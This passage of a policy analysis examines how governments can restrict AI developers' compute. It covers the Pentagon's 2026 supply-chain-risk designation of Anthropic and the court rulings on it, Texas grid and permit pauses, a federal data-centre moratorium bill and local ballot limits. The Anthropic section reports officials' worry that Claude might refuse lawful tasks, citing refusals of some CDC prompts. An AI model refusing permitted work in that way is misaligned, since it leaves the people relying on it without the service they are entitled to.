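Another part of the Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If the armed forces needed a very large cluster, the president could make a cloud company serve them first, and a commercial developer might lose capacity. An order to leave the chips idle, or to rent them to anyone except one developer, would be much harder to justify, because the Act is meant to get supplies to the military, not to keep them from a company whose product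 worries the government. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it, and a cloud company could cite that case against an order that went beyond the Act.

The Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to providing an off switch, because it lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. It is uncertain whether those facilities include data centres, and the power would not help with a safety problem in peacetime.

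Officials could instead ask a provider to act under its own terms of service, as Amazon did with Parler. That requires no new law, but the law limits when the government may threaten a company to get its way. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A developer could rely on that ruling if officials had pushed its provider to drop it because of its public views. It would have a weaker case if they had acted on evidence that its model was dangerous. The government has more freedom when it decides what to buy, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to use that freedom against Anthropic.

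## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The US military, like any large customer, can mostly choose which companies it buys from. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that it would stop buying from Anthropic and told its other contractors to stop doing business with the company. Amazon and Google, which rent Anthropic most of its compute, are both military contractors. Taken literally, the order would have cut Anthropic off from its data centres as well as its government customers.

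### The contract dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people on their own. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

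Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a contractor should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said other AI companies had never asked for a veto. Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task in combat. They pointed out that in 2025 a commercial version had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*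 (2026), Anthropic submitted media reports to the court identifying this operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer defends the department, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what a critical system will do.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. Anthropic publicly refused two days later.

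### One post and two designations

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, effective immediately. In the same post he directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

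The Pentagon issued the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes this as the first time the government had publicly designated an American company under these laws.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What they had to stop doing | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of 27 February | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the military | All business with Anthropic | Struck down in August |
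| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The department and suppliers of its national security systems | Using Anthropic's products in those systems | Struck down in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The department and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products in the department's work | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Section 3252 covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of government purchases. Newsmax notes that an interagency review could extend a designation to civilian agencies. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

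Both laws apply to Anthropic as a seller. They let the government keep Claude out of its own systems, including when Claude is part of another company's product. Anthropic is the customer when it gets compute from Amazon and Google, and neither designation forbids a contractor from renting servers to it; only Hegseth's post covered those rentals.

The Justice Department described the section 3252 designation narrowly in court. It said contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It also said they could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon could separately tell them not to.

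### What the post would have done to Anthropic's compute

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since December 2022. Nvidia's chips go into military computers, often through other companies, and the post covered "suppliers" and "partners" as well as contractors. Microsoft and Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them. A literal reading of the post would have covered that too, because investment is a commercial activity.

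If these companies had obeyed the post and kept their military business, Anthropic would have lost nearly all of its compute and had trouble replacing it. Four of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute hold the military cloud contract. The fifth, Meta, has offered its AI models to the military, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches military satellites.

The ban did not cover companies that merely traded with a military contractor, so a neocloud with no military customers could have kept buying chips from Nvidia and renting them to Anthropic. But few such companies could have freed up hundreds of thousands of chips, and Anthropic would have had to move its work to them while serving millions of users. The post would have been much less dangerous to Anthropic if cloud computing had been divided among fifty companies of similar size, only some of which worked for the military.

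Literal enforcement would also have hurt the military. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months, but the department used Claude through contractors' platforms. If those contractors had immediately stopped all business with Anthropic, the department would have lost access to Claude.

The department also depends on the companies it was threatening. Replacing Amazon's cloud or Microsoft's software throughout the armed forces would take years. The suppliers also might not have chosen the military over Anthropic. Anthropic's deal with xAI alone is worth up to $15 billion a year, more than the four cloud companies can earn in total from their shared military contract. The comparison leaves out the cloud companies' other military sales, but it suggests that suppliers had a financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer.

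None of the four companies is known to have cut Anthropic off. After the formal designations arrived in early March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said that Claude would remain available to their customers outside defence work. Microsoft said it reached that conclusion after its lawyers studied the designation, and it filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency order. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said shortly before the post that he hoped the two sides would settle but that it would not be the end of the world if they didn't. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include all four companies, later joined three other trade groups in a brief for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

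SpaceX's agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is further evidence that military contractors did not feel bound by the post. But the companies announced the agreement in May 2026, after a court had blocked the post, so it is unclear whether SpaceX would have made the deal without the court's ruling.

Anthropic's customers were more nervous. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company about the risks of being associated with it, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Losing that revenue would eventually have affected its access to compute, which it rents partly with money from sales.

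### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges to a section 4713 designation must go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin heard the rest of the dispute in California. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the post, the section 3252 designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. Her final ruling, on 27 August, favored Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

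The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on commercial activity and argued that only the formal designation had legal consequences. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer said at the July hearing that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchasing steps in the statute. On that view, contractors had never been required to stop doing business with Anthropic. Yet Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, and the government had refused to agree to an order against it.

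Lin disagreed that the post had no legal effect. She called the ban a secondary boycott, pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target. As written, any company that did business with both the department and Anthropic between 27 February and 26 March violated it. The department could also have enforced it by quietly denying such a company its next contract, so contractors had good reason to take it seriously even though it had no legal basis.

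She then rejected the section 3252 designation. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as referring to hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract negotiations. The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained which less intrusive measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, instead of the department's intelligence under secretary.

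The government's factual case was also weak. Michael's assessment warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes, but conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

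The timing also suggested to Lin that the stated reason was a pretext. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would be odd if officials suspected the company of sabotage.

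Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Courts apply a test more lenient to the government when it reacts to a contractor's speech as a customer. She held that this test did not apply, because officials had tried to control companies' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with government contracts. She would have ruled the same way under that test, and the breadth of the measures counted against the government under either one.

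She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect. Her order permanently bars the government from enforcing the measures, but the department can still lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. The case depended on the meaning of a few words in section 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it.

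The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's reason. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to RedState, but thought motive did not matter under this law. National Law Review reports that he found Lin's reading of section 3252 reasonable, because the word "adversary" implies hostility. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about Anthropic's status even if they agreed about its motives.

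Lin and Katsas described the technical risk differently. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage terms on the models the military was using. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as saying that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might fail to act when needed. Both can be true, because Anthropic can't change an installed model but decides how to train the next one.

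The weakness in the majority's argument is that the military tests each new model before installing it. Testers would probably notice if a model had been trained to refuse a whole category of tasks. Tests are less reliable for rare combinations of circumstances, so the department's worry had some basis. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited.

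Anthropic argued that the department could have ended its contracts without the designation, which would have done less damage to the company's reputation. The majority thought that ending the contracts while citing the same security concerns would have been just as damaging. It also questioned how much harm Anthropic had suffered, given that its reported valuation had since passed $900 billion, and accepted that the department could remove Claude completely instead of reviewing its use system by system.

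The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin more directly on the constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, since officials had kept working with the company through its years of public advocacy on AI safety. It also held that letting Anthropic object after the designation was enough, given the need to act quickly.

The courts ruled differently partly because they were reviewing measures of different breadth. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the department's own work, while Lin was also considering a ban on unrelated business. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It could say so partly because Lin had blocked the wider ban two weeks earlier. That ban would have threatened most of Anthropic's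 compute, and the court would have found it much harder to call that harm contained.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith must give in to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

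Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

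### How wide a ban on contractors can be

Under the California ruling, the government can refuse to have Claude in a military system, but no existing statute lets the defence secretary decide whom a contractor such as Amazon serves in the rest of its business. The D.C. Circuit did not question that limit, so the ban on commercial activity would not return even if Anthropic lost a rehearing.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling greatly increases the number of companies the government can designate. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can suspend a customer for not paying. A company might also be at risk of designation simply because it can send out updates. CCIA, one of the trade associations that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) to the breadth of the court's reading and the uncertainty it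 creates for contractors.

Cloud companies fit that description too, because their terms of service let them suspend customers. A defence secretary who could not lawfully order Amazon to drop an AI developer might therefore threaten to designate Amazon. The secretary would still need to find a real security risk, and using the designation to punish a supplier for its other customers would invite a First Amendment lawsuit. But a supplier might give in before a court could rule. No official is known to have made such a threat against Anthropic's suppliers. Designating a cloud company would also be riskier for the military than designating Anthropic was, because the military would have to find another cloud provider.

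Even the designation that remains in force can affect more than defence work. Contractors cannot provide or use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether that includes accounting software that runs on Claude, or a company-wide tool that staff working on the contract also use. Some contractors may find it easier to remove Claude everywhere. A large cloud company has more reason than most to work out which uses are prohibited, because it earns money from selling Claude and from renting Anthropic the chips that run it.

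## Pauses and bans on electricity for data centres

Towns, counties and states can refuse to let a data centre be built or connect to the grid, though they have no say over who buys Nvidia's chips, and many began to do so in 2026. Texas stopped approving grid connections for large data centres in August, voters in about 40 places approved limits in November, and a bill in Congress would halt construction across the country. Only the federal bill treats AI itself as a main danger. The other measures mostly concern electricity bills, water and noise, but they could affect how much compute a frontier developer has in a few years.

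### How a large site gets power

An operator that wants to power a data centre from the grid asks the local utility for a connection and joins a queue. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power stations can handle the extra load, and what the utility would have to build if they can't. The operator then signs a contract for a maximum demand in megawatts. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the staff of Texas's utility regulator proposed a standard contract for large users in November 2026. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection equipment, and its minimum bill would depend on the peak demand it had signed up for.

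Operators can also generate their own power, usually by burning gas on site. Some do this only until their grid connection is ready, while others keep the generators for outages.

The utility measures how much power a site draws, but the reading can be the same for a chatbot, a training run or a bitcoin mine. However, Meta reported in 2024 that a data centre's power use could swing by tens of megawatts when the chips training its Llama 3 model paused or restarted together. A utility that saw such swings might guess that somebody was training a large model, but not whose model it was or how many operations the run had used. Batteries can also smooth out these swings. A cloud company knows which customer rents which chips, while the utility may know only who owns the building.

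### Texas pauses its grid approvals

Most of Texas runs on a grid that lies within the state, so federal regulators have little authority over it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates this grid, and the state's Public Utility Commission supervises ERCOT.

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, set rules for very large electricity users. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, expected 130 to 150 gigawatts of new demand by 2030, on a grid where demand peaked at 86 gigawatts in 2024. Data centres were only part of the reason, and COMPASS's *Senate Bill 6* (2025), a University of Texas guide to the law, also mentions factories, oil and gas operators and crypto mines.

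Large non-critical users must now accept cuts when ERCOT has to black out some customers to protect the grid, according to Utility Dive. Users of 75 megawatts or more can also volunteer to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators. An operator that wants to connect directly to an existing power plant needs the commission's approval after an ERCOT study, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that approval is automatic if the commission doesn't respond in time. These rules do little to limit AI development, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume a run that loses power for an afternoon close to where it stopped.

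Governor Greg Abbott went much further on 3 August 2026, telling the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in the connection process before letting any more move forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the requests then waiting at about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, with data centres making up about 90 per cent. Many of these projects will never be built. When ERCOT sorted its queue in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from the current round of studies and put only 204, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top tier.

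ERCOT responded to the governor on the same day by pausing Batch Zero, its first group study of users of 75 megawatts or more. It also stopped giving data centres and crypto mines of that size permission to switch on. Most developers had put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), so a one-gigawatt project had $50 million at stake. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) states that the directive was "not a moratorium on data center development", though the difference was small for a finished building waiting for power.

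The governor asked each project about its tax breaks, power, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not about what its computers would be used for. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) points out that the same directive covered AI, crypto and cloud storage.

Abbott's directive does not expressly exempt sites that generate their own power. But it covers only projects that would connect through ERCOT, so National Law Review concluded that a site running entirely on its own generators might not be covered. A site in one of the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region might not be covered either.

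Abbott partly closed that gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas turbines need air-pollution permits, so new self-powered sites now faced a pause too. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the agency then suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

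The permit pause ended in mid-November, before ERCOT finished its audit. At least one permit soon went to SpaceX, xAI's parent, for a $24 billion data centre at its Starbase site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause appears to continue, as National Law Review found no public notice lifting it as of 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. By 3 December, 95 per cent of projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

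### What the new governor of Texas can stop

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to ban all data-centre approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. She takes office on 19 January 2027. She has since said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

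That could leave out a great deal of capacity. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy, which counts about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and another 4.6 with permits. Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* cites the property company Cushman & Wakefield, which counts only 4.7 gigawatts under construction. The gap may arise because Modo counts the full planned size of a site once work begins, while Cushman & Wakefield counts only the buildings in progress.

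Hinojosa's power over new approvals also has limits. John Hall, who runs a Houston environmental research centre, said in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that extending the moratorium was largely within the governor's authority. But state commissioners serve six-year terms, and Hinojosa may have to wait until September 2027 to appoint anyone to the environmental agency. Sandra Haverlah of the Texas Consumer Association said that Abbott had won the commissioners' cooperation partly because he had appointed their leaders.

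The legislature could settle the matter sooner. A majority of the state Senate has signed on to a bill that would, from September 2027, set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks. If the bill passed and Hinojosa then lifted her moratorium, a developer that met the rules could build as large a training cluster as before.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June as H.R. 9442 (LegiScan, 2026).

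The bill counts a site as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and is built either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or to cool its hardware with liquid. Two servers with eight H100s each would use about 20 kilowatts. Racks of ordinary servers usually use less, so the 20-kilowatt threshold leaves out many older data centres that can draw more than 20 megawatts.

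From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building an AI data centre, or upgrade one. This would halt half-finished buildings, which neither Abbott nor Hinojosa has proposed, and would apply even to data centres that generate their own power on site. Existing data centres could keep running. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but it treats server racks as part of the data centre, so replacing old racks with faster ones could count as one. If so, developers would be limited to the chips they already had.

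The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share AI's gains with workers, and keep new data centres from raising household bills or harming the environment. Those laws would also have to bar subsidies, guarantee union jobs and let affected communities reject a data centre, and one of them would have to expressly end the moratorium. No developer could meet these conditions itself. The bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium, though the Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

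Companies with half-built sites would probably sue for compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment, but the bill's freeze, unlike that one, might not be temporary.

To stop developers from taking their chips elsewhere, a separate part of the bill would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, and of products containing them, for use in AI data centres or in training or running AI at scale. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. No country has such laws, so the ban would at first apply everywhere, and it would not offer the licences or quotas that the AI Diffusion Rule did. It would also cover re-exports, which are shipments between two foreign countries, so it could block a processor shipped from Taiwan to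 a data centre in Germany.

In March, the Associated Press thought the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Democrats have since won control of both chambers, and Sanders renewed his demand within days. But the bill expires in early January, and President Trump could veto a new version. Members of Congress also haven't agreed on which AI proposals to pursue, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and Sanders has also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

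### What a developer can train on 20 megawatts

An H100 in a working data centre uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. A 20-megawatt site can therefore run

20,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 14,300 H100s.

If each chip again achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the site performs about 5.7 × 10^18 operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations takes

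10^25 ÷ (5.7 × 10^18) ≈ 1.75 million seconds,

or about 20 days. The table does the same calculation for the 25-megawatt cap that many towns have chosen and the 75-megawatt threshold for Batch Zero.

| Power limit | H100s it can run | Days to reach 10^25 operations | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 14,300 | 20 | 203 |
| 25 MW | 17,900 | 16 | 162 |
| 75 MW | 53,600 | 5 | 54 |

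A site just under the federal limit could thus match GPT-4's training compute in about 40 days. The "at scale" test might still cover such a site, but a town rule based only on megawatts would not.

A fixed power limit also allows more computing as chips improve. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, which gives roughly 1.5 times as much computing per watt as the H100. With those chips, a 20-megawatt site would reach 10^25 operations in about 13 days. California's SB 1047 measured clusters in operations per second, so its threshold would have covered clusters that used less power as chips improved.

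Many sites above 20 megawatts have nothing to do with frontier AI. El Capitan, the liquid-cooled supercomputer that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts, so the federal bill would block a similar machine at a new site. Some bitcoin mines submerge their machines in liquid to cool them and would also fall under the bill, although bitcoin chips can't train an AI model. The limit also applies whether a site trains new models or runs existing ones for users.

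Under a construction ban, the largest developers could keep training on the chips they already have. Even xAI, which had the smallest fleet of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, could reach 10^26 operations in about five days if it used all its chips for one run at the same efficiency. A ban would do more to prevent the next increase in scale than to stop training at the current scale, and it would do the most harm to developers that had not yet built much.

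Developers can also train one model at several sites. Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), an opinion piece against the moratoria, notes that Microsoft links data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta to do this. Reaching one gigawatt under a 25-megawatt cap would take 40 sites, which is hardly practical, but a developer doesn't need to do so as long as it can build in a neighbouring county without a cap. The federal bill counts "otherwise connected" sites under common control as one data centre, but doesn't specify whether a fibre-optic link counts as a connection.

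### State and local moratoria

Local pauses began well before the 2026 election. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) found that towns or counties in at least 14 states had imposed them by December 2025. A one-year statewide pause on new hyperscale data centres took effect in New York in July 2026.

By the best count, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. The count comes from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after all the results were in. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same total, but other counts are higher.

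| Count | Measures | Outcome reported | What may explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | 41 | 40 for limits | All results in |
| Engadget | 45 | 33 passed, 6 more expected to | Early on 4 November, with five places yet to report |
| FOX 2 Detroit, citing Rosebud Consulting | 45 implied | 44 for limits, 1 against | Method not explained |
| More Perfect Union | 47 | 44 passed | Eight results still incomplete |
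| Ballotpedia | At least 50 | 46 of 47 decided votes for limits | Covers all of 2026 |

The competing totals appear in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) and *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy group More Perfect Union. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports Ballotpedia's total. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

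About half of the measures were in Ohio. Two cities there, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for outright bans by more than three to one, but many measures elsewhere were narrower. Some apply only above 25 megawatts and others last only 180 days, according to National Law Review. A ten-year ban in Kansas applies only to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a site with closed-loop cooling could stay below the limit however many chips it held.

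The votes were very local. Slade and colleagues put the total at 265,967 ballots, or fewer than 6,000 per measure on average, and 77 per cent of the ballots favoured restrictions. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to benefit because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. That would help hyperscalers and raise costs for developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

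A single county can still delay a very large project. Live Trading News reports that on election night, Effingham County, Georgia, postponed a decision on OpenAI's planned Project Camellia by two weeks. The site would draw 3.2 gigawatts, enough to power about 2.3 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The research firm Cleanview counts nine states whose governors have promised or imposed a pause. Together, these states have 41 per cent of planned US data centre capacity. Goldman Sachs, which counts differently, puts the share at 45 per cent but expects the halts to be short. Some companies might respond by starting projects before the new rules take effect.

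### Gas turbines and the companies that make them

Data centres commonly avoided the grid even before Texas paused grid connections. In the spring of 2025 environmental lawyers counted 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, which had no air permits for them. xAI's supporters argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits. In July the county approved 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, enough for about 176,000 H100s. The turbines let xAI expand faster than the local grid would have allowed, and residents are still fighting the pollution.

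A developer that orders a large gas turbine now will have to wait. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's supply. In December 2025, GE Vernova said it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, and at that rate it would take about four years to clear the backlog.

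Transformers, which change the voltage so that a site can use the power, are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers of large transformers were waiting about two and a half years and that the United States imported about 80 per cent of its supply. More companies, including Hitachi Energy and several South Korean firms, make transformers than make large turbines, but a site that generates its own power usually needs transformers too.

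No government has yet tried to use the turbine makers as a chokepoint for AI. They would be a weaker chokepoint than ASML or TSMC, because a developer can switch to smaller gas engines, converted jet engines or fuel cells, although switching costs money and reduces efficiency. The turbine makers also sell mainly to power companies, so a government that wanted to stop turbines from supplying data centres would need an end-use control that followed the electricity from the power plant to its customers.

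Moving to another state is usually easier. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27 per cent of planned US capacity, but that a 10 per cent cut there would reduce big technology companies' AI spending by only 1.6 per cent. Going abroad takes longer and needs the federal government's cooperation. For example, OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, but its chips need US export licences. Elon Musk responded to the Texas result by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

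### What supporters want, and the industry's case against

Supporters of local limits mostly talk about how data centres affect their own homes. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that voters kept bringing up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on doors. FOX 2 Detroit reported that Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, who studied opinion in Ohio before the vote, found the same worries about bills and grid reliability in cities, suburbs and farming areas. In a Gallup poll cited by Slade and colleagues, 72 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment or quality of life.

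The federal bill also aims to address harms from AI itself. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and Amodei on the loss of office jobs. But many of the conditions for ending the moratorium concern utility bills, the environment, subsidies and local consent. A coalition of local residents and people worried about superintelligence can win votes, but it could split if developers start paying for their own power and recycling their water, because most residents would then have what they asked for and the rest of the coalition would have gained only a delay.

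The industry's main reply is that data centres can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, so another large customer that pays its share leaves less for others to pay. Life:Powered, a campaign run by a conservative Texas think tank, cites Alabama Power, which has applied to cut customers' rates by $160 million in 2027, or about $100 for each of its 1.6 million customers, and credits data centres for most of the reduction. Life:Powered also cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute in which doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by 3.5 per cent, if household demand stayed the same.

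The argument is sound when the data centre does pay. If a utility builds power lines for a site that never opens, its other customers may have to cover the cost. Minimum bills like those in the draft Texas contract deal with that problem directly. They address residents' worries about bills more precisely than a ban on building would, though they do nothing about noise or water. Life:Powered's comparison of states is weaker evidence. Texas and Virginia have many data centres and below-average electricity prices, but cheap power may be one reason the companies went there.

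Opponents also warn that a slowdown would help China. Live Trading News quotes Jensen Huang as saying that China has twice as much energy as the United States, whose main advantage is chips. This is not a very convincing objection to a pause in one state, because the project would probably go to another state, and export controls prevent an American developer from simply moving its best chips to Shanghai. It is a better objection to the federal bill, which would stop American construction indefinitely while Chinese companies kept building with Huawei's chips. The bill's export ban would offset some of China's advantage by ending sales of the H200 there.

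## Proposals to halt frontier training through control of chips

Some researchers want to use chip suppliers to stop anyone, in any country, from training an AI model above an agreed size. This would be broader than export controls, which keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and limits on electricity, which slow construction in particular places. No government has adopted such a plan. To enforce one, governments would have to track nearly every advanced chip in the world, including those already sold.

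### A pause button made of registers, quotas and licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let an international body halt training runs above a limit such as 10^25 operations. One co-author is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

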